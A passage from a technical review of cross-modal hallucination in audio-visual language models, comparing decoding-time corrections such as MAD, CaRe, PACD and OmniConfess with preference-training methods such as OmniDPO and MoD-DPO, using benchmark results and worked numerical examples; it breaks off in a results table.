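Yan and colleagues also claim that modality preference causes hallucinations. Hallucinated answers had clearly higher scores for the misleading inputs, but a probe shows only that a vector contains a pattern that predicts the outcome. The model may not use that pattern, or the pattern may reflect an answer the model has already computed. To test for a cause, researchers would have to change the vector along the direction the probe found and see whether the false "yes" disappears.

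### What the training captions explain

Leng and colleagues looked for the cause in the training data and found that hallucinated answers tended to have higher co-occurrence scores. But that result combines three models, including GroundingGPT, which answered "yes" to nearly every question about sound regardless of the pair.

The score is also the same whether we are predicting trees from birdsong or birdsong from trees. Suppose 10,000 captions mention trees, 200 mention birdsong and 180 mention both. The score is only 180/10,200, or about 0.02, although 90% of the captions that mention birdsong also mention trees. That 90% is the better predictor of whether birdsong will make a model report trees.

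Other results from Leng and colleagues suggest that co-occurrence isn't the whole explanation. They asked about pairs of sights and sounds in both directions. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected 90% of the absent objects but only 44% of the absent sounds, and FAVOR rejected 85% and 53%. Differences this large would be surprising if co-occurrence were the only cause.

A larger language model also reduced one kind of error more than another. In LLaVA-OneVision, which takes no audio, increasing the language model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters raised resistance to common-sense errors, such as calling a black banana yellow, from 55% to 75.5%. This suggests that a larger language model relies less on what is typical when the picture shows something else. Resistance to false associations between objects rose only from 91.5% to 93.5%, but it had little room to improve.

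### Weighing the explanations

Suppose a model leaves the siren out of its description of the street. Three possible causes would lead to different results in the tests above:

| Cause | Audio-only run | Logit lens at the audio tokens | Late attention to video blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak audio encoding | Siren missed | No word for a siren | Siren still missed |
| Picture overrides the sound | Siren reported | "Siren" or similar | Siren reported |
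| Language prior overrides the sound | Siren often missed | "Siren" or similar | Siren still missed |

Weak encoding accounts for some errors. In *Probing Audio-Visual Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models through the Lens of Audio*, Gong, Feng and colleagues found that most leading models struggled to say which of two sounds was louder or to count sounds. Chen and colleagues asked models to name the sound in clips that showed its source. Most did considerably worse when the frames were black. When the soundtrack was silenced instead, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B still chose the original sound 46.6% of the time, so a model that recognizes sounds poorly can still get many answers right from the picture. But weak encoding doesn't explain why blocking the picture helps a model describe a soundtrack that the picture gives no clues about.

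For those swapped clips, the best-supported explanation is that the picture overrides evidence the model has. The knockout results support this explanation most directly, while the logit lens and the recovery rates from single-modality runs give it weaker support. The explanation applies mainly to everyday sounds in small open models, because Selvakumar and colleagues tested few examples of speech and couldn't inspect the internals of closed models such as Gemini.

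A language prior may matter more when the answer is "yes" or "no". *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs* found parts of VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV in layers 15 to 18 that respond to conflicts between sound and picture. The model's answer became settled only around layer 25, and the paper argues that the model had detected the conflict and then overwritten it with a memorized expectation. In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, three versions of the same model differed considerably in which answer they favored, but all stayed near chance when asked whether sound and picture matched, so changing the bias had not made the model better at telling matches from mismatches.

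Correlated training data is a different kind of explanation because it concerns how a model came to rely on the picture or on its expectations. It is compatible with either kind of override. It could also explain poor sound recognition, since training does less to teach a model to recognize sounds that it can usually infer from the picture.

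## Correcting answers without retraining the model

When a model has evidence about the soundtrack but answers from the picture, it may be possible to recover the right answer without changing the model's weights. Researchers have proposed several methods, each of which runs the same model on complete and altered versions of the input and uses the differences to adjust the answer. Most build on a technique called contrastive decoding.

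### Applying the same shift twice

Contrastive decoding compares the logits that a model computes with an input and without it:

$$z_{\text{new}}=(1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{with}}-\alpha\,z_{\text{without}}=z_{\text{with}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{with}}-z_{\text{without}})$$

The bracketed term is the shift the input caused, and α sets how much of it to apply again. In the first section's example of the silent dog, the question alone gave a gap of +2 in favor of "yes", and the clip moved it to +0.5. With α = 1, the formula applies this shift of −1.5 again, so the gap becomes −1.0 and the answer changes to "no".

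Developers usually limit the choice to tokens that were already plausible given the full input. Without this limit, a token with a logit of −8 with the clip and −30 without the clip would rise to +14, although the model gave it almost no probability in either case.

The formula was designed for a single image and a question, and it can fail when one input misleads the model about another. Suppose that for CMM's silent hammer and the question "Did you hear hammering?", the gap between "yes" and "no" is +1.0 in the joint run, −1.5 with audio only, +1.2 with video only and +0.5 with text only. The right answer is "no", which the model gives with audio only. But contrasting the joint run with the text-only run at α = 1 gives +1.5, a stronger false "yes", because the picture caused most of the shift between those two runs. Contrasting the joint run with the video-only run isolates the effect of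 the sound, but this effect is only −0.2 when the picture is present, so α would have to exceed 5 to change the answer.

*MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures. Contrasting the joint run with the other three at once lowered accuracy on AVHBench from 76.9% to 73.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 77.4% to 70.4% for VideoLLaMA2-AV. A method for video with sound therefore has to choose which shift to strengthen.

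### AVCD: choosing by attention

*AVCD* (Audio-Visual Contrastive Decoding; Jung, Jang and Chung, 2025) bases this choice on attention. It adds up the attention that the last token gives to the video, the soundtrack and the text, averaged over all layers, and treats the modality with the largest total as dominant. It then masks the most-attended tokens in the other two. If text is dominant, it makes one run with parts of the video masked, one with parts of the audio masked, and one with both. These runs rely more on the text, so subtracting them reduces the text's influence.

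To combine the runs, AVCD replaces the logarithm of an average probability with the average of the logarithms. The two results are almost the same for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 (−0.598 and −0.602), but not for 0.9 and 0.1 (−0.69 and −1.20). The approximation is therefore least accurate when masking changes the prediction most, which is when the masked input matters. On 100 AVHBench samples, Jung and colleagues found that masking changed the output less than adding noise did.

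To save time, AVCD skips the extra runs when the model is already confident about the next token, so it doesn't correct confident hallucinations.

Jung and colleagues report that AVCD improved accuracy on AVHBench by 6% for VideoLLaMA2 and 11% for video-SALMONN. These are relative gains, so a 6% gain would raise accuracy from 70% to 74.2%. When Chung and colleagues tested AVCD on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, accuracy rose by 0.9 points on AVHBench and 0.6 on CMM.

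The gains are probably small partly because attention is a poor measure of influence, as the experiments inside the model showed. AVCD's rule also doesn't make it favor the modality that the question is about. If text is dominant when someone asks about hammering, AVCD strengthens the misleading picture along with the soundtrack.

### MAD: asking which modality the question needs

Modality-Adaptive Decoding (MAD) gets this information from the model. It adds "which modality is needed (audio, video, or both)?" to the question and reads the logits for the three answers. Softmax turns these logits into relevance scores *r*ₐ, *r*ᵥ and *r*ₐᵥ. MAD then combines the four runs.

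Chung and colleagues write the combination as a sum of four contrasts: the effect of the picture with and without the sound, and the effect of the sound with and without the picture. Collecting the terms for each run gives these weights, where γ is the overall strength:

| Run | Weight |
|---|---|
| Joint | 2 + 2γ*r*ₐᵥ |
| Audio-only | 1 + γ(*r*ₐ − *r*ₐᵥ) |
| Video-only | 1 + γ(*r*ᵥ − *r*ₐᵥ) |
| Text-only | −γ(*r*ₐ + *r*ᵥ) |

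The weights always add up to four. For the hammer question, suppose the relevance scores are 0.80 for audio, 0.05 for video and 0.15 for both:

| Run | Gap | Weight at γ = 1 | Product | Weight at γ = 2.5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | +1.0 | 2.30 | +2.30 | 2.75 | +2.75 |
| Audio-only | −1.5 | 1.65 | −2.475 | 2.625 | −3.94 |
| Video-only | +1.2 | 0.90 | +1.08 | 0.75 | +0.90 |
| Text-only | +0.5 | −0.85 | −0.425 | −2.125 | −1.06 |
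| Total | | 4 | +0.48 | 4 | −1.35 |

The answer changes from "yes" to "no" at a strength of about 1.4. Chung and colleagues use 2.5, which they chose by trying six values on 100 examples from each benchmark.

The result also depends on how strongly the relevance scores favor one option. In one of the paper's examples, a question about whether seagulls are audible, the scores are 0.53 for audio, 0.22 for video and 0.25 for both. With those scores, the total for the hammer clip at a strength of 2.5 would be +0.87, and the model would still wrongly answer "yes".

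MAD raised accuracy on the three dominance categories of CMM from 72.7% to 81.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 73.5% to 81.3% for VideoLLaMA2-AV. The gains on AVHBench were smaller, from 76.9% to 81.6% and from 77.4% to 79.4%, respectively. Rewording the relevance question made little difference.

Asking about relevance accounts for only part of these gains. With all three scores fixed at one third, VideoLLaMA2-AV still reached 79.4% on CMM, keeping about three quarters of the full improvement. At a strength of 2.5, equal scores give the joint run a weight of 3.67, each single-modality run a weight of 1, and the text-only run a weight of −1.67. With these weights, the method averages several runs and subtracts the language prior, whatever the question is about. When Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison with OmniVinci, equal scores did slightly better than MAD on CMM (85.9% against 85.4%)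 but worse on AVHBench (73.7% against 75.1%).

Results for free descriptions are less encouraging. In one of Chung and colleagues' examples, a video shows a motorcycle with its engine off while someone mows grass nearby. The unmodified model described an engine revving. With MAD, it wrote that it couldn't tell what the sound was, which removed the hallucination but still failed to identify the mowing. On AVHBench captions, Rong and colleagues measured almost no change in accuracy with MAD, from 5.96 to 5.88 out of 10 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 6.28 to 6.30 for Qwen3-Omni.

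Conflict-Aware Decoding (*CAD*, 2026) builds on MAD. The "CAD" in Rong and colleagues' results is an older method, Context-Aware Decoding.

### RED: adding only the relevant shift

*Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation* (Ra, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RED, that uses a simpler combination. The model first classifies the question from its wording alone. For a question about sound, RED adds the shift caused by the soundtrack alone (the audio-only gap minus the text-only gap) to the joint gap. The hammer clip gives +1.0 + (−1.5 − 0.5) = −1.0, so the answer becomes "no".

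RED treats questions about the relation between sound and picture separately. For these it adds the part of the joint result that the two separate shifts don't explain:

$$z_{\text{joint}}+z_{\text{text}}-z_{\text{audio}}-z_{\text{video}}$$

Suppose someone asks whether the soundtrack matches the video, and the gaps are +0.2 joint, +1.0 audio-only, +0.8 video-only and +0.9 text-only. Neither audio nor video alone can settle the question, and each leaves the gap close to the language prior of +0.9. The formula gives −0.7, which lowers the joint gap from +0.2 to −0.5 and changes the answer to "no".

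Ra and colleagues report that RED raised Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on CMM from 82.2% to 89.2%. The largest gains on AVHBench and SVHalluc were 6.3 and 3.8 points. Before combining the scores, RED centers them using a set of unlabeled examples. Centering can remove a general bias toward "yes", and removing that bias is enough to raise accuracy on a test where half the answers are "no". A fair baseline would be the unmodified model with centered scores.

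The same paper tests whether corrected models rely more on the relevant input. Ra and colleagues replaced that input in AVHBench items so that the right answer changed, and counted how often a model got both versions right. Three models did so 59.7% of the time on average when given only the relevant input, but 44.0% of the time when given both inputs. Replacing the irrelevant input, which should change nothing, changed 17.0% of the answers. Existing contrastive methods had similar problems even when they improved accuracy, so higher accuracy doesn't show that a model relies more on the relevant input.

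### CaRe: steering the model's internal state

CaRe, the method in *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs*, changes vectors inside the model instead of its final logits. It asks the same relevance question as MAD, but without the clip. If the answer is "both", CaRe makes no change. Otherwise it runs the model with only the relevant modality and compares the answer with its answer with both modalities.

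If the two answers differ, CaRe repeats the joint run and adjusts the vector at the last token of the prompt:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h_{\text{joint}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{relevant}}-h_{\text{joint}})$$

It does this in the last three layers. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, α falls from 0.8 to 0.5 across those layers when the single-modality run is reasonably confident, and from 0.5 to 0.2 when it isn't. An α of 0.8 moves the vector four fifths of the way to its value in the audio-only run. The rest of the sequence still contains both inputs, so later tokens can draw on either.

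On CMM's visual and audio dominance questions, accuracy rose from 70.5% to 85.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and from 73.0% to 86.9% for MiniCPM-o 2.6. On AVHBench, it rose from 69.8% to 82.3% and from 73.4% to 80.2%, respectively. The published F1 scores show that most of the improvement came from rejecting false claims. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on AVHBench's questions about sound, hallucination resistance rose from about 36% to 67%, while perception accuracy fell from 99% to 95% because the model missed a few more sounds.

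The CaRe paper reports that its steering works better than switching to the single-modality answer whenever the two runs disagree. In disagreements about sound on AVHBench, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was right 63.1% of the time with steering and 54.2% with switching. But as noted earlier, the paper's figures for these disagreements don't match its main results, so the advantage of steering is uncertain.

### PACD: questioning an agreed answer

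CaRe does nothing when the joint and single-modality runs agree, although the answers they agree on can also be wrong, as OmniVinci's results on SVHalluc showed. PACD, from Sun and colleagues, is designed to correct errors whether or not the runs agree.

If the joint, audio-only and video-only runs disagree, PACD normally takes the answer from the more relevant single-modality run. It uses MAD's answer instead if MAD strongly prefers an alternative and the single-modality run isn't very confident. This rule is meant to stop MAD from discarding good evidence. In OmniVinci's results, MAD gave the wrong answer to 111 of the 1,272 questions that the more relevant run had got right.

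If all three runs agree, PACD analyzes the last ten layers of the joint run. For each layer, it calculates whether attention to the relevant modality pushed the output toward the agreed answer or an alternative. It can overturn the agreed answer if the alternative has enough support and neither the relevant run nor MAD is too confident.

The support test is lenient, since at the paper's reference settings only two of the ten layers need to favor the alternative, and the typical layer can slightly favor the agreed answer. The confidence test probably matters more. If all four runs prefer an answer by the same clear margin, MAD's combined margin is four times as large and PACD keeps the answer. PACD can change the answer when the margins are small, or when the wording of the question favors the answer much more strongly than the clip does. PACD may therefore work largely by overturning answers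 that rest on a language prior.

| Model | CMM (dominance) | AVHBench | SVHalluc |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2-AV-7B | 77.3% → 82.4% | 72.6% → 80.6% | 51.7% → 60.4% |
| OmniVinci | 82.4% → 87.4% | 71.1% → 78.8% | 50.9% → 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 78.0% → 84.6% | 75.8% → 82.4% | 60.2% → 65.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.4% → 87.3% | 75.5% → 82.0% | 64.7% → 68.8% |

With OmniVinci on SVHalluc, PACD corrected 570 of the 806 answers that were wrong despite agreement, while MAD corrected 23. PACD raised overall accuracy by 12.8 points, a net gain of about 308 correct answers, so at least about 260 right answers must have become wrong. The paper does not give the actual number. Nearly all the improvement was on questions of meaning, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 75.7%. On questions of timing, it rose from 45.8% to 46.4%.

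PACD has six settings, which Sun and colleagues tuned on about 10% of each benchmark. They report scores on the full benchmarks, apparently including the questions they used for tuning.

### OmniConfess: testing a fixed answer

The methods described so far act before or while the model answers. OmniConfess applies the token-dependence test described earlier after the model finishes answering, keeping the answer unchanged during the test.

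For a yes/no question, Rong and colleagues' method calculates how much each input contributed to the gap between "yes" and "no", and keeps only the contributions of the relevant inputs. For the hammer clip, the joint gap is +1.0 and the gap without the soundtrack is +1.2, so the soundtrack contributed −0.2. Because this is negative, the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Rules written for each task determine which inputs are relevant, so the model doesn't make this choice and can't get it wrong.

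The rule ignores how confident the model was, which can be a problem when sound and picture agree. Suppose a dog is visibly and audibly barking, and the gap is +3.0 with both inputs and +3.1 without the soundtrack. The soundtrack's contribution is −0.1, so OmniConfess would change a confident and correct "yes" to "no".

For longer answers, OmniConfess gives each token a risk score. The score rises if the relevant inputs count against the token, if they contribute less to it than the model's remaining preference for it does, or if irrelevant inputs support it. In "I can hear a dog barking", the word "barking" would score high if its support came from the video. OmniConfess joins neighboring high-risk words into spans and has the model rewrite only those spans.

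Rong and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, OmniHalluBench. They collected 5,900 examples from six datasets and had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer them. Another model and a researcher rated the answers, and the team kept the hardest 60% of the examples. Only 39% of the remaining 3,540 come from the two audio-visual benchmarks (721 from CMM and 645 AVHBench captions). The others use images (906 from PhD and 365 from HaloQuest) or text alone (468 from PubMedQA and 435 from RAGTruth).

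With OmniConfess, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's average F1 over the six datasets rose from 54.8 to 65.1. The next table covers only the CMM questions and includes Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B. "Majority vote" means sampling several answers from the unmodified model and choosing the most common.

| Method, F1 on CMM questions | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.07 | 74.56 | 76.36 |
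| Majority vote | 71.96 | 80.72 | 78.82 |
| AVCD | 69.08 | 74.32 | 56.94 |
| MAD | 72.80 | 78.21 | 73.61 |
| OmniConfess | 82.15 | 80.24 | 80.50 |

AVCD lowers Nemotron's F1 by more than 19 points. It also lowers the harmonic mean of recall on "yes" and "no" questions from 79.5 to 40.0, so the modified model must have answered at most 40% of one of these groups correctly. MAD also makes Nemotron worse, although it helps both Qwen models. These results show that a correction tested on a few models can make another worse. Nemotron has a hybrid architecture, and AVCD's masks may not work as intended if some of its layers don't use attention, but this is only a guess.

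OmniConfess improves all three models, but on Qwen3-Omni a majority vote does slightly better without removing any inputs. OmniConfess also uses task-specific prompts, such as an instruction to judge CMM questions about sound only by what is audible, so some of its gain may come from the prompts. On AVHBench captions, the accuracy score for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B rose only from 5.96 to 6.38 out of 10.

### MPRC: learning when to trust the answer

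Dong and colleagues leave the omni-modal model unchanged but train a small classifier to correct its answers. They designed their method, MPRC, for the binding errors in OmniHalluc-L, where removing the soundtrack would also remove evidence the model needs. MPRC instead shifts the soundtrack by 30 or 60 seconds, shifts segments of it, or swaps neighboring 60-second segments. If a claim depends on when a remark was made, the model's confidence should change when the remark moves.

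The classifier predicts whether a claim is true from the model's original answer and confidence, its text-only answer, and the changes that each altered soundtrack caused. Dong and colleagues split the videos into five groups, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every group. The classifier judges each claim separately and receives no information about which claims are paired.

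| Model | Unmodified | MAD | MPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 32.06% | 34.06% | 36.22% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 41.55% | 44.62% | 51.09% |
| OmniVinci | 31.17% | 31.94% | 32.89% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36.22% | 38.33% | 41.44% |

The scores are strict-pair accuracies. Qwen3-Omni's overall gain of 9.5 points is well beyond what chance would explain. Its largest gain was on attribution across distant moments, where the score rose from 44.1% to 56.4%. OmniVinci's gain is small enough that chance could explain it.

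However, most of Qwen3-Omni's gain doesn't depend on the altered soundtracks. A classifier that didn't use them still reached 49.7%, so the extra runs added only 1.4 points, and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The classifier mainly learned to interpret the model's existing confidence, which includes correcting a badly placed threshold between "yes" and "no".

MPRC also needs labeled videos similar to those it will be used on. In each round, the classifier learned from about 510 of OmniHalluc-L's 638 videos. MPRC also raised scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points on two multiple-choice benchmarks, OmniVideoBench and WorldSense, but Dong and colleagues trained a new classifier on labeled questions from each.

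### What the extra runs cost

All seven methods need logits. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | Runs besides the joint one | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AVCD | Up to three masked runs per token | Attention weights |
| MAD | Relevance question, audio-only, video-only, text-only | None |
| RED | Relevance question, then up to three others | Unlabeled examples |
| CaRe | Relevance question, one single-modality run, and a repeated joint run if the answers differ | Internal vectors |
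| PACD | The same as MAD | Internal vectors, some labeled questions |
| OmniConfess | One for each removed input, plus any rewriting | Relevance rules for each task |
| MPRC | Text-only and about three or four altered soundtracks | Labeled videos |

The number of runs is only a rough guide to speed. On 200 examples with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the CaRe paper reported average times of 4.4 seconds for the ordinary joint run, 4.8 for AVCD, 6.7 for CaRe and 16.6 for MAD. A few very slow examples raised MAD's average, and its median was 8.8 seconds. Chung and colleagues found AVCD slower than MAD with the same model, at 9.5 and 6.7 seconds per token, so speed also depends heavily on implementation. PACD took about 3% longer than MAD in Sun and colleagues' tests, and RED took 1.5 times as long as the unmodified model to produce its first token.

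The extra runs require more computation when answers are long. A yes/no question may need only one token, but MAD computes four sets of logits for every token of a description. OmniConfess can rescore a finished answer, but it still raised the average time for AVHBench captions from 2.7 to 7.9 seconds.

### Questions that need both inputs

Correction is easiest when one input is relevant and the other is a distraction. It is harder when the question needs both inputs, such as which of two dogs is barking, because suppressing either one removes evidence.

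MAD handles questions that need both inputs by changing the signs of its weights. With a relevance score of 0.8 for "both" and 0.1 for each single modality, a strength of 2.5 gives the joint run a weight of 6 and each single-modality run a weight of −0.75. MAD then favors answers that the model gives only when it has both inputs. CaRe does not correct answers to these questions. PACD does not use the score for "both" when it chooses between the two single-modality runs, so it can adopt an answer based on only one input. OmniConfess adds up the separate effects of the inputs, so it can miss an effect that arises only from their combination.

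These corrections have mixed effects on general audio-visual tests. Chung and colleagues found that MAD improved VideoLLaMA2-AV by 0.5 to 2.3 points on three of them. In Sun and colleagues' tests on FutureOmni, which asks what will happen next in a video, MAD lowered VideoLLaMA2-AV's accuracy from 38.8% to 36.3% and OmniVinci's from 52.7% to 51.7%. PACD, despite its one-sided choice, raised the models' original scores to 40.0% and 53.5%. CaRe changed accuracy on Daily-Omni, another general test, by half a point or less.

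### Questions sent to the wrong input

A wrong relevance score can make a hallucination worse. If the model assigned 0.80 to video and 0.05 to audio for the hammer question, MAD's total at a strength of 2.5 would be +3.71 instead of −1.35, and the model would be much more confident in its false "yes".

This rarely happened in published tests. Models answering CaRe's relevance question chose the intended modality for 99.5% to 100% of the CMM and AVHBench questions. When the researchers varied its wording and the order of the options, agreement was at least 95% in 85 of 96 combinations. But the questions in these benchmarks usually name the modality or use verbs such as "hear" and "see", so the results don't show how well a model would handle an ambiguous question, such as the earlier one about an ambulance in the video.

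### Closed models

Companies that offer closed models often withhold the logits, and few let customers read or change internal vectors. Dong and colleagues therefore reported results for closed models only in their unmodified form.

Decision models such as Cloudflare's Clef-omni may be an exception, since a probability of "yes" contains the same information as the gap between the two logits:

$$z_{\text{yes}}-z_{\text{no}}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

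A probability of 73% corresponds to a gap of +1.0, so a customer could apply MAD's weights to the results of four ordinary requests if the service accepts clips with an input missing and returns unadjusted probabilities.

If a model returns only text, a customer can still ask the question again with just the relevant input and use the new answer if it differs from the first. The earlier results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B suggest this would help on items like CMM's but hardly at all on AVHBench.

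## Retraining the model to use the right input

Training changes the model's weights, so it takes more work at the start than correction at answer time. But the trained model needs only one run per answer. The hard part is making the training data, because a model can get most ordinary clips right by guessing the sound from the picture.

### Training on AVHBench's own kind of question

Kim and colleagues tried this on Video-LLaMA, the early model that answered "yes" to nearly everything in AVHBench. Its developers had trained it without audio. Kim and colleagues trained the small network that connects the audio encoder to the language model, using recordings with written captions. They also fine-tuned the language model on the 87,624 automatically generated questions described earlier, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

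The table shows the effect of each change. The first three columns give accuracy on AVHBench, and the last gives accuracy on AVinstruct, a multiple-choice test not used in training.

| Training | Visible things | Sound | Do sound and picture match? | AVinstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | 50.2% | 50.0% | 43.6% |
| Audio connection only | 52.8% | 58.1% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
| AVHBench-style questions only | 79.1% | 76.6% | 50.8% | 44.2% |
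| Both | 83.9% | 77.3% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

The gains in the first two columns are large, but the training and test questions came from the same two video collections and the same procedure. A model can learn a lot from such questions without using the clip, for example to answer "no" whenever a question about sound names a tree or a bed. The matching question is worded the same way for every clip, so it offers no such clues, and the training questions alone added less than a point on that task. But matching is also the only task that needs both inputs, which could explain the small gain too. Running the trained model on the text alone would help distinguish the two explanations.

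The transfer results show the same pattern. On AVinstruct, the training questions alone raised accuracy by 0.6 points, while the better audio connection raised it by 9. On VAST, a set of captioned videos, the training questions alone lowered the accuracy rating GPT-4 gave the model from 4.04 to 2.58 out of 10. With both changes, the rating rose to 5.09, so the questions helped once the model had a working audio connection.

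Some interference also remained. The fully trained model got 81.1% of the questions about sound right without the picture and 77.3% with it.

### Learning from a better and a worse answer

Fine-tuning gives the model only right answers to copy. Preference optimization adds a wrong answer to each example, so it can penalize a particular mistake, such as reporting barking because a dog is visible. The usual method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Each example has an input *c*, a preferred answer *y*⁺ and a rejected answer *y*⁻. DPO compares the model in training, *p*_θ, with a frozen copy from before training, *p*_ref, and minimizes

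$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^+|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+|c)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(y^-|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-|c)}\right]\right)$$

Here σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), and β, usually 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracketed term rises to 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.626.

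This formula does not require the preference to depend on the soundtrack. If sound and picture agree, the model can learn to prefer the right answer using the picture alone.

### OmniDPO: comparing clean and noisy inputs

In *OmniDPO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to close this gap with two kinds of pairs. Their dataset, OmniDPO-10k, contains 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos. The paper later appeared at AAAI, an AI conference.

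For the first kind, the audio model Qwen2-Audio describes the soundtrack in words. Qwen2.5-VL, which takes no audio, then answers a question about the video twice, once with the description and once without. The answer given with the description is preferred, and the other is rejected. Any sound that Qwen2-Audio makes up can therefore end up in a preferred answer.

The second kind keeps the preferred answer and changes the input. The model should find the answer more likely with the clean soundtrack than with a noisy one, and more likely with the clean video than with a noisy one. The total loss adds these two comparisons to ordinary DPO with equal weight. (The paper's own DPO formula divides one logarithm by another, apparently a misprint.)

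Both comparisons seem necessary. With only the video comparison, Qwen2.5-Omni's hallucination resistance on CMM's audio-language questions fell from 78% to 63%.

### MoD-DPO: separating relevant and irrelevant inputs

*MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) trains the model to keep its answer when the input irrelevant to the question is damaged, and to change it when the relevant input is damaged.

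*MoD-DPO* uses 18,112 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made from 10,854 videos, often by combining the picture from one file with the sound from another. GPT-4o wrote the answers from separate descriptions of the sound and picture, taking details for the rejected answer from the wrong modality. In an example from the supplement, the question is whether a chair is making sound while a dog pants. The preferred answer is "no", because only panting is audible. The rejected answer is "yes", because the dog "can be seen barking on the noisy chair". This is a weak test of listening, since few people would expect a chair to make a sound, but the rejected answer does make the intended mistake of using the picture to answer a question about sound.

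Let *G* be the logarithm of the preferred answer's probability divided by the rejected answer's. For a question about sound, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\left(\tau G-\beta G_{\text{ref}}-\beta_{\text{inv}}G_{\text{picture damaged}}+\beta_{\text{sens}}G_{\text{sound damaged}}\right)$$

where *G*_ref comes from the frozen copy and τ = β + β_inv − β_sens. For a question about the picture, the two damaged inputs change places. Chaubey and colleagues set β to 0.1, β_inv to 0.02 and β_sens to 0.05, which makes τ 0.07.

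The training step treats the results for damaged inputs as fixed numbers, so the extra terms change how strongly the model learns from each pair but don't directly change how it answers a damaged clip. A version called MoD-DPO++ adds a penalty based on the text-only answer, with a weight of 0.05.

### One clip in both methods

In the silent dog example, the question is "Is the dog barking in the audio?", the preferred answer is "No" and the rejected answer is "Yes". Suppose the model's logit for "Yes" is higher than its logit for "No" by 1.5 with both inputs, by 2.5 when noise hides the sound, and by 1.0 with the question alone. When noise hides the picture, the logit for "No" is higher by 0.5.

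OmniDPO's comparison of clean and noisy sound works as intended, because it encourages a "no" that depends on the soundtrack. Its comparison of clean and noisy video is less suitable here. The probability of "no" is 18% with the clean video and 62% with the noisy one. If training raises the clean-video probability to 40%, the video part of the loss is 0.655 when the noisy-video probability stays at 62%, but 0.644 when it falls to 50%. The loss therefore rewards a lower probability of the correct answer when noise hides the dog, although the picture is irrelevant to the question. The video comparison makes more sense for answers that draw on both inputs.

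In MoD-DPO, the expression inside σ is

0.07 × (−1.5) − 0.1 × (−1.5) − 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.05 × (−2.5) = −0.09

How much the model learns from a pair is proportional to a factor of one minus σ of this number, and here that factor is 0.52. If the model had favored "no" by 2.5 without the soundtrack, the factor would have been 0.46. With MoD-DPO, the model therefore learns a little more from pairs in which the sound matters. The real answers used in MoD-DPO are full sentences, so *G* adds up over many words and the difference can be larger.

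As the paper defines it, the text-only penalty works against its stated purpose. It subtracts 0.05 times the text-only value of *G*, which is −1.0 here. This raises the total to −0.04 and lowers the strength to 0.51, so the model learns slightly less from a question whose wording misleads it. The paper's final formula puts the penalty outside σ, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. The code may differ from both versions.

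### Fewer false sounds, or fewer misses?

The next table gives perception accuracy and then hallucination resistance for Qwen2.5-Omni on AVHBench. The two papers report very different starting scores, so only rows from the same paper are comparable.

| Paper | Training | Visible things | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDPO | None | 88.6% / 59.7% | 98.8% / 36.4% |
| OmniDPO | OmniDPO | 78.7% / 90.1% | 94.9% / 60.1% |
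| MoD-DPO | None | 76.8% / 91.6% | 94.9% / 59.8% |
| MoD-DPO | DPO | 75.4% / 93.3% | 93.5% / 65.9% |
| MoD-DPO | OmniDPO | 75.6% / 95.1% | 86.4% / 75.2% |
| MoD-DPO | MoD-DPO++ | 86.4% / 90.0% | 93.8% / 73.0% |

In the OmniDPO paper, the method raised accuracy by about ten points on both tasks, but it also made the model miss more of the things that were visible. When Chaubey and colleagues trained with OmniDPO on their own data, accuracy rose by only 1.2 and 3.4 points, compared with 4.0 and 6.0 points for MoD-DPO++. OmniDPO still had higher hallucination resistance on both tasks, so MoD-DPO++'s larger accuracy gains came from missing fewer real objects and sounds.

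MoD-DPO++ also raised accuracy on the matching question from 54.7% to 69.7%. Before training, the model rejected almost every soundtrack, accepting only 9.8% of the originals. After training, it still accepted only 43.3%.

The text-only penalty made little difference. It raised average accuracy on AVHBench from 79.7% to 80.4%. On CMM's language-dominance questions, where it should help most, MoD-DPO++ was less than a point better than the untrained model on either measure.

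### Training on clips that disagree

*Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) swaps soundtracks during training to make sound and picture conflict, because adding noise only weakens the evidence in the soundtrack. If a video of a dog is given the sound of typing and the prompt is "Describe what you hear," the paper's method, ACPO, trains the model to prefer a caption about typing to one describing the dog. A second type of pair uses the original caption of sound and picture, and trains the model to give it a higher probability with the original soundtrack than with the new one.

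They trained only the audio connection of VideoLLaMA2-7B-AV and ran the other methods on the same model:

| Training | AVHBench, sound: accuracy | CMM, visual dominance: perception / resistance | Captions of swapped sound: CIDEr |
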